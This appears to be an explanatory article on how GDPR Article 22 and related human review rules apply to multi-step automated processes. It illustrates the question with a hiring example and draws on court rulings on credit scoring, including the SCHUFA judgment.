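# Which steps of an automated process require human review

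## What is a human review rule, and which step of a process does it apply to?

A human review rule is a legal requirement that a person with authority to change an automated decision about somebody examine it, either before it takes effect or after the affected person asks. These rules matter because banks, employers, schools, welfare offices and app-based work platforms use software to sort the people they deal with. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022), in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, gathered more than 70 European court rulings, regulators' decisions and official opinions on the subject. The disputes clustered around credit scores, benefit fraud checks, computed exam grades, and the shifts and penalties that platforms assign to gig workers.

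Most of these rules apply to "a decision". That works well enough when one official or program decides yes or no, but less well for the chains of steps that most large organisations use to handle people.

### A hiring process with four steps

Suppose a company advertises a job and 1,000 people apply. Software scores each application. The company has set a cut-off and drops applications that score below it without examining them further, which leaves 100. A recruiter reads those 100 with the scores in view and shortlists 10. A manager interviews the 10 and hires one.

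| Step | Who or what acts | People going in | People dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Software | 1,000 | 0 |
| Cut-off | Software | 1,000 | 900 |
| Shortlist | Recruiter, who sees the scores | 100 | 90 |
| Hire | Manager | 10 | 9 |

The score is an intermediate output, meaning something that software produces before the final step, such as a rank, a flag or a recommendation. The manager's choice is the final decision, which determines the outcome. Of the 999 people who do not get the job, 900 are rejected at a step where nobody at the company looks at them.

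The numbers above are invented, but a similar case occurred in the 1980s. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes a British medical school that had far more applicants than places. The school built a program to help sort applications, using admission files from earlier years, when people had made the selections. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the earlier selectors had done so. The bias entered at the sorting step, regardless of what staff did with the sorted applications afterwards.

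### Three duties that pass for one

People use "human in the loop" for three quite different duties, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

One kind of rule requires the company to have a person, rather than software, make the decision. Somebody must go through all the applications, including the 900 low-scoring ones, with the power to keep any of them. This applies to every applicant, whether or not anyone complains. At five minutes each, 1,000 applications take about 83 hours.

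A duty to re-examine on request takes much less work. The software may turn people down by itself, but a rejected applicant can ask for a person to look again. If 20 of the 900 ask, the company reads 20 applications. The rule protects only applicants who know that software rejected them and that they may object.

Under the duty to supervise the system, a person watches how the software behaves over many cases and can correct it or switch it off. The supervisor need not look at any particular application. They might find that the cut-off removes women twice as often as men without knowing whether applicant number 437 deserved a better score. This is system-level evaluation, which examines a pattern of decisions and does not give any individual a review. The EU's AI Act contains a supervision duty for "high-risk" systems, which include software for filtering job applications. The Platform Work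 Directive, the EU law on app-based work, also contains a supervision duty.

The AI Act's duty does not yet bind hiring software. The EU has amended the Act to postpone its high-risk obligations, and adopted the change on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products (Barczentewicz, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*).

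A company could supervise its software very carefully without opening any of the 900 applications, and a recruiter who read all 1,000 could still miss the pattern.

### What Article 22 of the GDPR requires

The best-known human review rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies when three conditions hold together: there is a decision, software makes it alone, and it has legal consequences for the person or affects them about as seriously.

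A human review rule applies only if there is a decision, which Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna describe as a particular resolution about a person, formal enough to be distinct from the steps that prepare or support it. By that description a score looks like preparation, though the EU's Court of Justice later complicated this in a ruling on credit scores.

For the rule to apply, the decision must also rest "solely" on automated processing. This includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, which is what the hiring software does when it scores an applicant. "Solely" means that nobody had meaningful involvement, and a person who only rubber-stamps the machine's answer does not count. If a bank employee weighs a computer's credit assessment and then decides on the loan, the decision is only partly automated and the rule does not apply.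 Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that many of the risks are much the same for partly automated decisions, because people may follow the computer blindly.

Finally, the effect must be legal or "similarly significant". Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without any human intervention as an example, so losing a job opportunity can qualify.

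Where all three conditions hold, an organisation may still let software decide in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it, and that law contains its own safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must give the person safeguards. Under the regulation, these include "at least" the rights to obtain human intervention, to put one's point of view and to contest the decision. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, the Irish Data Protection Commission's public guide, is looser, stating that the safeguards "may include" these rights. Software may not decide on the basis of sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, without explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and suitable safeguards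 are necessary even then.

Article 22 therefore contains two of the three duties. The first is to have a person decide, and the second, to re-examine a decision on request, applies only where an exception has lifted the first. An applicant whom software lawfully rejected under the contract exception can demand that a person look at the case. Article 22 gives no such right to an applicant whom the recruiter rejected after seeing the score and properly reading the application, because a person has already decided.

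### Where the rule came from

The idea predates the GDPR by four decades. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna trace it to the French data protection act of 1978, which prohibited automated decision-making in judicial, administrative and private decisions that assessed human behaviour by profiling someone's personality. The act also gave people the right to know and challenge the reasoning behind automated processing that affected them.

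Other European countries wrote their own data protection laws. According to Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, the European Commission feared by 1990 that the differences between these laws would hinder trade within the common market. This led to the Data Protection Directive of 1995, whose Article 15 contained a provision similar to the French one.

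Each member state writes its own law to implement a directive. Belgium implemented Article 15 as a prohibition on fully automated decisions, while Sweden read it as a right to opt out of them. Under a prohibition, the hiring company may not run a fully automated selection unless an exception applies. Under an opt-out, it may run one on all 1,000 applicants until somebody objects, and few applicants will object to a cut-off they have never heard of.

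Courts and regulators seldom applied Article 15. In 1998 the French supreme court held that it did not cover a computer comparison of a physiotherapist's billing with that of colleagues, because the comparison did not aim to define the defendant's personality. Later the French data protection authority found that the country's university admission system, which used software to select applicants in bulk, much like the hiring example, breached the rule. The authority ordered universities to add a procedure with meaningful human intervention.

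The GDPR, enforceable since May 2018, kept the core of the rule but added explicit consent as an exception. It also dropped the requirement that the processing evaluate aspects of a person, so the argument that succeeded in France in 1998 would no longer be enough. The GDPR still calls the rule a "right", so the old dispute over whether a person must invoke it continued. In 2018 the board of EU data protection regulators said that Article 22 is a general prohibition, which applies whether or not the person does anything, and the Court of Justice sided with that reading in the credit score ruling.

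The text of Article 22 may change again. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It wanted to replace the article's "right not to be subject" with a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this turned a prohibition into a permission. The member states, who negotiate in the Council of the EU, were not persuaded either. In April 2026 the Council's presidency explained in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) that its compromise kept the prohibition with limited exceptions.

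That compromise kept one loosening, but only in a recital, which is explanatory and not binding. Under it, a decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. Barczentewicz, who wanted a more thorough reform, calls this the Commission's most useful clarification and regrets that it was demoted to a recital. It would help the hiring company considerably, because the company could hardly argue that no person is able to read 1,000 applications and would no longer have to. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) adds a small limit, that an organisation choosing among equally effective automated methods should pick the least intrusive one.

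That draft would also add a definition of "scientific research" to the GDPR, but it does not define "decision". According to Barczentewicz, the Council would leave the board of regulators to set the criteria for profiling decisions under Article 22.

None of this is law yet. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the final talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to do so in February 2027. Until the talks produce a new text, the 2016 wording applies.

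### Which step is "the decision"?

In the hiring example, the manager's choice is the obvious step to call the decision, because it comes last, determines the outcome, and is what the company would point to. If it is the decision, a person makes it, and Article 22 does not apply to any step of the process.

For 900 of the applicants this is an odd answer, since the manager chose among ten other people. Software rejected the 900 by applying the cut-off, and nobody checked the result. The company can reply that the cut-off only narrows the pool from which people choose, and that no decision has been made until somebody is hired. The GDPR's preamble gives the example of recruiting "without any human intervention", but this is of limited help because people do intervene in this process, though never for those 900 applicants.

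Perhaps the scoring step decided the outcome, since the cut-off only compares each score with a threshold. An outside vendor may well have done that scoring. The decision could also be traced to the person at the company who chose the threshold. That person may have chosen it because the recruiter had time for only 100 applications, but had no particular applicant in mind. For the 90 people the recruiter passed over, it is hard to know how much the scores on the screen influenced the decision.

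The choice among these answers determines who can claim an explanation of an automated decision. Nobody can if the decision is the manager's, but 900 people can if it is the cut-off. The answer also determines whether the employer or the vendor has to provide the review, and what the reviewer looks at, which could be a finished choice among ten candidates or an application that no one has opened.

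## How can a process with several steps slip past a rule about decisions?

When a program refuses an online loan application in one step, each of Article 22's three conditions is either met or not met. In the hiring example, whether a condition is met depends on the step and the applicant. For instance, the scoring runs without human involvement, but a score has no effect until somebody uses it.

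*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) calls arrangements like this multi-stage profiling systems and describes five complications in applying Article 22 to them. It argues that courts and regulators would struggle to find readings that are clear, fair and consistent for many realistic cases. The five complications overlap a good deal in practice, and the hiring example contains all of them.

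### Review that reaches only some people

A company can generally take a process outside Article 22 by adding enough human input, yet still have no human involved in some people's cases. The hiring company can truthfully say that a recruiter reads applications and a manager interviews every finalist, even though no one sees the 900 applications that the cut-off removes.

Real employers run processes like this. In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published *Recruitment rewired*, a report on automated hiring. According to its *Introduction*, the ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025, and most of those it spoke to thought the rules on automated decisions were unlikely to apply to them. The ICO concluded that 16 of them were probably making such decisions.

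The ICO often saw signs that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of the weaker candidates, although employers usually pointed out that managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and picked the candidates themselves. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report, describes a case study in which a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everybody, but in practice concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button.

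The ICO handles this complication by asking about each candidate separately. On that approach, the hiring company has made 900 solely automated decisions and 99 that a person took, all within one process. This is sensible, but having a person review every application would take a lot of time. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. At five minutes each, one person would need about 833 hours, or 21 working weeks, to read them all, and employers buy the software largely to avoid that.

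### Ninety rejections overturned, none of them in one group

The cut-off is easy to spot because the company knows that nobody opens the 900 files, but a process where somebody opens every file is a harder case.

Suppose the company abolishes the automatic cut-off. The software now only recommends rejecting the 900, and recruiters must read each file and either confirm or overturn the recommendation. They overturn 90, or one in ten. An auditor would probably take that as evidence that the review is real. Now suppose we split the 900 by where the applicants got their qualifications.

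| Applicants the software recommends rejecting | Number | Overturned by recruiters | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified in the company's own country | 700 | 90 | 12.9% |
| Qualified abroad | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 900 | 90 | 10% |

If the recruiters had overturned one recommendation in ten in both groups, about 20 of the applicants who qualified abroad would have got through. The probability of none getting through would have been 0.9 to the power of 200, which is less than one in a billion, so chance does not explain why none did.

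The overturn rate has two other possible explanations. The software could be unusually accurate about people who qualified abroad, so that the recruiters found nothing to correct, or the recruiters could be unable to tell a good foreign diploma from a poor one and so go along with the score. To find out which, the company could ask another recruiter who knows foreign qualifications to read 50 of the 200 files without seeing the scores. If that recruiter would keep five or six of those applicants, the original review was doing nothing for this group, and their outcomes were exactly what the software would have produced by itself.

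This check works only if the group is reasonably large. With only 15 applicants who qualified abroad, there would be no overturned recommendations about one time in five just by chance. Someone also has to think of splitting the figures this way, and there are many ways to split 900 people.

Article 22 concerns a decision about one person. But no single file among the 200 shows that the review was not meaningful, since each records a score, a few minutes of a recruiter's time and a confirmation. The problem is visible only in the pattern across the files, which the applicants never see and the company may not have seen either.

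### Where in the chain is the decision?

Binns and Veale also found it unclear which point in a chain of steps counts as the decision. They wrote that there "seem no easy answers to this quandary" in case law or official guidance, and they did not try to solve it.

*Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* (Davis and Schwemer, 2023) describes a hypothetical tool called LEGALESE that finds earlier, similar cases for an official who must decide whether somebody gets a welfare benefit. If the tool's output is only a recommendation, the official makes the only decision and Article 22 does not apply. If the output is itself a decision, the office that uses the tool may have to comply with the article.

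The GDPR does not define "decision", and EU law has no general definition. Davis and Schwemer began with the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, who wrote in 2001 that deciding about someone ordinarily involves "the adoption of a particular attitude, opinion or stance towards that person". Bygrave also separates decisions from the stages that prepare, support, complement or head them off. An applicant's score of 41 out of 100 fits the first description quite well, since it amounts to an opinion about the applicant. But it also prepares a later choice, so by Bygrave's second point it is not a decision. Bygrave's account is a good starting point, but it does not settle whether a score is a decision.

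The Advocate General in the credit score case, who proposes a ruling before the EU's Court of Justice gives judgment, appeared to endorse Bygrave's remarks. He also inferred that the legislators wanted "decision" to have a broad meaning, because they had chosen not to define it. Davis and Schwemer noted that he cited no authority for this, and they offered some arguments of their own.

Three arguments support applying the GDPR's rule on automated decisions to earlier steps in a process as well as the last one. First, under Recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble, a decision "may include a measure". The recital's examples, refusals of online credit and automated recruiting, are far less formal than rulings by a court or an agency. Second, this reading fits the rule's purpose. In 1992, while the EU was drafting the GDPR's predecessor, the European Commission warned that a machine's result has an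 "apparently objective and incontrovertible character" and that a person might give it too much weight. If any human at the end of the chain were enough to avoid the rule, it would fail in just the situation that worried the Commission. Third, the article's wording doesn't limit it to the last decision in a process, and a process can contain several.

They concluded that "decision" should cover recommendations and other measures that lead to a particular result for the person.

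On this reading, the word "solely" still limits the rule to decisions that software takes alone. Davis and Schwemer were replying to the objection that the word would be pointless if the rule also applied where a person is properly involved. They argued that a decision with human input stays outside the rule, but an earlier, fully automated decision in the same process can fall inside it. In the hiring example, the manager's hire is a human decision and the cut-off is an automated one.

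That reply works well for the cut-off but is less convincing for the 100 applications that the recruiter read with the scores in view. Davis and Schwemer would ask how much the automated step itself affected the applicant, rather than whether the recruiter's involvement was meaningful, a requirement they think the regulators added without any basis in the text. But to learn how much a score of 62 affected an applicant, we have to know what the recruiter did with it, including whether they read the application and whether they ever went against a low score. Their test therefore raises the question of meaningful involvement again.

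The ICO's earlier guidance, *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR on fairness?*, directed organisations to find the step that "produces or overwhelmingly determines" the effect on the person. For the 900 applicants that step is the cut-off, and for a finalist it is the interview.

The ICO's newer draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), defines a decision broadly as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what somebody does or engage a person's rights. It excludes merely applying a rule that a human has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. It also excludes the yes-or-no questions employers use to screen out applicants, such as those with no right to work in the UK.

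The exclusion is reasonable for payment cards but awkward for the hiring company. "Drop every application that scores below 60" is a fixed rule that a human set in advance. The scoring involves analysis but doesn't reject anyone. A company that looked at the two steps separately could claim that neither is a decision. The ICO would be unlikely to accept this, since its *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes rejection below a set threshold as part of how automated hiring works. The scoring and the cut-off make a decision together, and a definition that examines one step at a time can miss it.

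In 2020, a Dutch court considered SyRI, a government system that linked official records and produced risk reports on people who might be committing welfare fraud. Civil society groups argued that submitting a risk report was already a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court agreed that a report affected people significantly, although it had no legal effect. But the court declined to say whether this was automated decision-making under the GDPR, and instead weighed the effect when it examined whether the legislation violated the right to private life.

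### Effects that could happen and effects that do

Binns and Veale asked whether the "significant" effects in Article 22 include those a decision could have, or only those it turns out to have.

The hiring software scores all 1,000 applicants, and its scores end 900 of the applications. If the rule covers every score that could end an application, it applies to all 1,000 applicants, including the person who gets the job. If it covers only the scores that do end one, it applies to the 900, but the company cannot know who they are until it has run the software, and by then it may already have broken the law.

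The answer depends largely on whether the effects are assessed before or after the software runs. Beforehand, only the possible effects are known, so an employer relying on explicit consent, for example, would have to ask all 1,000 applicants. Afterwards, the actual effects seem more relevant, since the person who was hired has nothing to contest. The wording of Article 22 does not distinguish between the two.

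The same outcome can also affect some people much more than others. A job rejection may be serious for somebody who has been out of work for a year, but it matters little to somebody with three other offers. Under the ICO's draft guidance, an organisation that cannot reliably identify which people a decision affects significantly should apply the safeguards to everyone. In practice, this comes close to treating a possible significant effect as an actual one.

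The company could also argue that the cut-off took very little from each applicant, because there was only one job and the average chance of getting it was one in 1,000. By that measure, almost no rejection from a popular job would be significant, yet the legislators used online recruiting as an example of a significant decision. It makes more sense to say that the 900 lost the chance to have a person consider them. If 50 employers use the same vendor's scores, an applicant with a low score may lose that chance 50 times, and each employer can still call its own part trivial.

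### Early steps that remove the later options

Even when everyone in a process gets a proper human decision, some may already have lost the outcome they wanted at an earlier step. Binns and Veale distinguish this from the problem of human review reaching only some people.

Say the company advertises a senior job and a junior job, and applicants ask to be considered for either. Software assigns each applicant to one of the two, and recruiters then read every application. An applicant assigned to the junior job gets a full and fair human review for that job, but nobody considers them for the senior one. The software has rejected nobody, so if the company counted rejections made without human involvement, it would find none.

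In the original example, the cut-off both leaves 900 people without review and limits the manager to the remaining 100, however good the manager's judgement is.

A step can remove an option without scoring it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, which matches jobseekers to vacancies in seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who studies it and chooses keywords. A platform uses the keywords to search the jobseekers' profiles and returns a filtered list. The analyst reviews the list and makes a preselection, and the employer then interviews people and decides. The audit reports that the agency has no documentation, standard terminology or audit trail for the choice of keywords.

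If a jobseeker's profile and the analyst's search use different words for the same skill, the search may not return the profile, and then the analyst never sees it. The analyst chose the keywords and the platform applied them, but nobody scored or rejected the jobseeker, so it is hard to find any decision about them, automated or human. Because nobody recorded the keywords, nobody can later reconstruct why the profile did not appear.

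One response is to require a person to make every decision about whether a candidate moves to the next stage, as the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* does for employers who want their software to count only as support. That would deal with the cut-off. It would do less for the junior pile, where everyone moves on, and it is hard to see how it could apply to the search, where nobody knows who is missing from the list.

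### Attention on the last step

*The Disconnect Between 'Upstream' Automation and Legal Protection Against Automated Decision Making* (Mireille Hildebrandt, 2022) reviews Binns and Veale's article for the online law journal Jotwell. Hildebrandt thought perhaps the most significant of the five complications was the last, that Article 22 directs attention to the final decision and away from everything that shaped it. Earlier automated steps affect the final decision-maker's "choice architecture", meaning which options they see and how those options look.

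This can happen even when the software excludes no people or options. In Hildebrandt's example, software estimates how much a person is willing to pay, and staff use the estimate in decisions about insurance, housing, credit or recruitment. Since a human makes the final decision, Article 22 does not apply. But the staff may follow the estimate because of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

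The UK's Home Office used a tool of roughly this kind to support visa decisions between 2015 and 2020. It sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, as *When is a decision automated?* describes. Anyone who examined only the final grant or refusal would have missed the step that used nationality. In the hiring example, the company may keep excellent notes on the ten interviews but no record of why the vendor's software gives points for an unbroken employment history.

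Binns and Veale pointed out that the GDPR's general duties apply to any use of personal data, even when Article 22 does not, so the company still needs a legal basis for scoring applicants in the early steps and must be open about it. Hildebrandt was less reassured, because software often works from patterns that are not personal data. "People who change jobs every year tend to leave early" does not describe any particular person. The software learned it from other people's records, and it becomes a fact about an applicant only when the software applies it to them. Article 22 was supposed to help with this gap, but it no longer applies once there is a human at the end of the process.

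### What different wording could repair

Davis and Schwemer disagree with Binns and Veale mainly about how much of the gap interpretation can close. Davis and Schwemer thought that a broad reading of one word would close much of it, and they expected the Court of Justice to favour that reading. Binns and Veale doubted that any reading would work across realistic cases. The two pairs disagree less than it seems, because Davis and Schwemer also reported the Advocate General's remark that the article's application depends on the circumstances of each case, which is close to what worried Binns and Veale. Hildebrandt accepted Binns and Veale's diagnosis, but wanted courts to decide each case in light of what the GDPR is meant to protect, and lawmakers to use the analysis when they write new rules for AI.

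Part of the problem is the drafting. Legislators could write that the rule applies to each person separately, so that the manager's interviews would not exempt the 900 unread files. The UK has partly done this. Since February 2026, its version of the GDPR has defined a solely automated decision as one made without meaningful human involvement, and the ICO applies this definition to each candidate separately. Critics cited in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) think the new UK rules are ambiguous and encourage token involvement. The same reform made most automated decisions lawful by default, with safeguards, so people now get weaker protection under the clearer definition.

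Drafters can settle whether a rule covers possible effects or only realised ones largely by choosing between "could affect" and "affects". The broader wording would cover some people who suffer no harm. That seems a tolerable drawback if they receive only a notice and a right to ask for review, but a more serious one if the rule is a prohibition.

Defining "decision" would also help, but the right scope is hard to choose. A definition limited to steps that remove a person from consideration would cover the cut-off but not the scores on the recruiter's screen. One that included every recommendation would cover those scores, but also LEGALESE and perhaps the order in which an email program lists applications. Hildebrandt saw a related risk in laws that apply only to data-driven AI, because they would leave out software that follows fixed rules, such as a points table.

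The wording of a rule can only partly address options that disappear early. A law could treat the sorting into senior and junior piles as a decision, but treating the Barcelona search the same way would create a duty towards everyone in the database whom each search failed to return.

No definition of a decision would help the 200 applicants who qualified abroad. A recruiter opened each file and could change the result, so the process would pass almost any test that looks at one case at a time. Helping these applicants requires comparing their results as a group with those of other applicants.

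It is also hard to word a rule so that it doesn't focus on the last step. Better wording can move the focus from the hiring decision back to the cut-off, but it still misses earlier choices, such as what data the software learned from and where somebody set the threshold. Those choices shape thousands of outcomes without being about any one person, so a right to contest a decision about oneself is poorly suited to challenging them.

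Davis and Schwemer wrote while the credit score case was still before the Court of Justice. The case was an unusually clear example of the problem of locating the decision, because one company calculated the score and another refused the loan.

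## Is a score a decision when someone else acts on it?

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency that tells its clients how likely people are to pay what they owe. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explains in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, that the agency puts each person in a group with comparable characteristics and assumes they will behave as the rest of the group did. The resulting probability is the score.

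OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score, which was 85.96% according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It explained in broad terms how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients decided whom to do business with.

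The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether the automated creation of a credit score is already a decision under Article 22 if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA objected that the question no longer mattered because it had erased the score. The CJEU answered anyway on 7 December 2023, in its first interpretation of Article 22.

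### How the score met the three conditions

Article 22 applies if there is a decision, software alone makes it, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. SCHUFA argued that it prepares decisions and that banks make them.

On the first condition, the CJEU read "decision" broadly, as Davis and Schwemer had expected. The term covers acts that affect a person in many ways, so it can include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.

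The judges dealt with the second condition in a single paragraph. They treated it as met because SCHUFA calculates its scores automatically and the calculation is profiling. They examined how SCHUFA produced the score, not who handled the application at the bank. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, describes a bank employee making the final decision and reports that companies had until then believed such a person's involvement was enough to prevent Article 22 from applying.

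For the third condition, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that a low score leads the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", so the score significantly affects the person.

Genicot finds it curious that the bank's reliance on the score came up under the third condition, since that reliance is the reason for calling the score a decision. Because of this placement, an employee who reads the loan application doesn't make the score any less automated. The employee's judgement matters only if it weakens the link between a low score and a refusal. How much human involvement takes the bank's own decision outside the rule is a separate question.

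### The gap in protection

The CJEU supported its reading with an argument, which the Wiesbaden court had already made, about what would happen if a score counted as mere preparation:

1. SCHUFA would make no decision, so Article 22's restrictions and safeguards would not apply to it, even though its score largely settles the outcome.
2. OQ could not ask SCHUFA for "meaningful information about the logic involved", because the GDPR gives that right only against whoever makes the automated decision.
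3. She could ask the bank, if the bank's refusal was itself an automated decision, but a bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.
4. SCHUFA would therefore have the information without a duty to share it, and the bank would have the duty without the information.

The judges called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22. The gap is wider if a bank employee refuses the application, because then neither company has the duty.

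In its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union concluded that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it creates a score for someone and another company "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits such scoring unless one of its exceptions applies.

The argument also applies to the hiring example if an outside vendor scored the 1,000 applications. The 900 applicants below the cut-off are in OQ's position, since the company that rejected them can't explain how the vendor awarded the points. If the company built the software itself, it has that information and part of the gap disappears. *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, by the Bird & Bird lawyers Boardman and Lölfing, suggests that courts may therefore be able to treat situations without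 such a gap differently.

### What an explanation of a score must contain

The gap argument centred on the right to an explanation, but the SCHUFA judgment did not settle what a credit agency has to tell people. An Austrian case settled that in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case.

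An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. When she tried to enforce that ruling, the enforcing court did not know exactly what to order, so it asked the CJEU. According to the CJEU's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

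Suppose an agency has recorded that somebody moved house four times in five years. A useful explanation might be that their score is 86 and would have been 91 with only one move. The person can then check whether the agency counted the moves correctly, and argue that moving is a poor predictor of whether they pay their bills.

Two months later, the regional court in Bayreuth, Germany, turned this into a detailed order. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the court told SCHUFA to state, for every piece of data it had used about a woman, what her score would have been without it. If an agency has recorded three missed payments, removing any one of them may leave the score unchanged, even if together they lower it. The court therefore also ordered SCHUFA to group similar entries that make no difference individually and to give the score without the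 whole group.

Trade secrets no longer block such explanations automatically. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed SCHUFA to keep its formula and weights secret. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, an agency that wants to withhold information must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the agency's interest against the person's. National law may not exclude access as a general rule.

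### How much reliance is "strong"?

The English text of the judgment describes the bank's reliance on the score in two ways. In the answer to the Wiesbaden court, the bank "draws strongly" on the score, while in the reasoning the score "plays a determining role". The German text uses *maßgeblich* in both places, and German was the language of the case. The word means something like "decisive", so a German judge may well expect more reliance than an English reader of "strongly" would. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* paraphrases the test even more loosely, as information that "significantly influences" a decision.

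The Advocate General had proposed a narrower test, in which the bank had to draw strongly on scores "in accordance with consistent practice". The judges left those words out of their answer, so it is less clear whether to look at the bank's usual practice or at the individual refusal.

The judgment's only evidence of reliance is that low scores led to refusal in almost all cases. This is weaker than it looks. Suppose two banks both require a score of at least 90.

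| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of 100 applicants scoring just below 90 | 97 | 97 |
| Refused, of 100 applicants scoring just above 90 | 12 | 95 |

People who score just below 90 are nearly the same in other respects as people who score just above it, so the large difference in refusals at Bank A must come from the score. Bank B turns down nearly everybody in this range, perhaps because few of them earn enough for its loans, and it would have refused most of them without seeing a score. Both banks refuse almost all low scorers, but only Bank A relies heavily on the score.

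The comparison needs the banks' own records, which neither SCHUFA nor a rejected applicant has. It also works only where a bank uses a cut-off. If the score is one of 20 numbers in the bank's own formula, there is no sudden jump, and somebody would have to recalculate the applications without the score.

Boardman and Lölfing think the judgment rests on a "questionable premise" because, in their experience, credit agencies' contracts typically require lenders to consider factors other than the score. They expect a lot of uncertainty, but think it is an overstatement to say the ruling affects every provider of predictive AI, because it concerns only outputs to which the recipient gives heavy weight.

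The point about contracts is fair, but it applies more to the Wiesbaden court's finding than to the test. When a national court refers a question, the Court of Justice interprets the law and takes the facts as the national court found them. If lenders do weigh other factors seriously, the score is not a decision under the test, which is the result Boardman and Lölfing want. A contract also records only what a lender promised to do, and a busy loans department may do something else.

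Cloisters defend the ruling on this ground. They think the judges recognised how much organisations rely on automated information and how little people question it, and were right to look at the automation's effect. They warn that the rule may cover suppliers of "advisory scores" even if they don't control how clients use the scores. Noguera expects consequences in health, insurance, housing and employment. None of this contradicts Boardman and Lölfing on the law, and the two sides differ mainly over how often people follow a score.

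### Who has to prove reliance?

German courts have disagreed about this since the judgment. In the Bayreuth case, several banks had refused a woman consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000. SCHUFA argued that she had to prove, for each refusal, that the bank had based its decision largely on a particular score. It added that its contracts forbade clients to process the score further by automated means.

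The regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth) presumed that companies rely on SCHUFA's scores because they pay for them, and left it to SCHUFA to prove otherwise. The court thought it would be highly unusual for staff in a largely automated mass business to look again at an application after a bad report. SCHUFA offered no evidence of how its clients decide. The claimant still had to show that a client had requested her score and then refused her a specific deal. She did, and the court awarded her €3,000 in damages. It did not extend its reasoning to much larger loans, where lenders usually treat even a good report as one criterion among several.

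Higher courts have been less favorable to the people being scored. In June 2025 the higher regional court in Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg, 2025) put the burden of proof on the person. It did not require the agency to explain how its clients decide, because the agency knows no more about that than the person does. In *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), the higher regional court in Munich (OLG München) refused to stop SCHUFA from scoring a person who had not shown that any decision rested largely on the score.

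PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that the higher regional courts have consistently found that the CJEU laid down no general presumption of reliance. The regional court in Leipzig had gone furthest in the other direction in May 2024, when it held that an abstract risk of reliance was enough.

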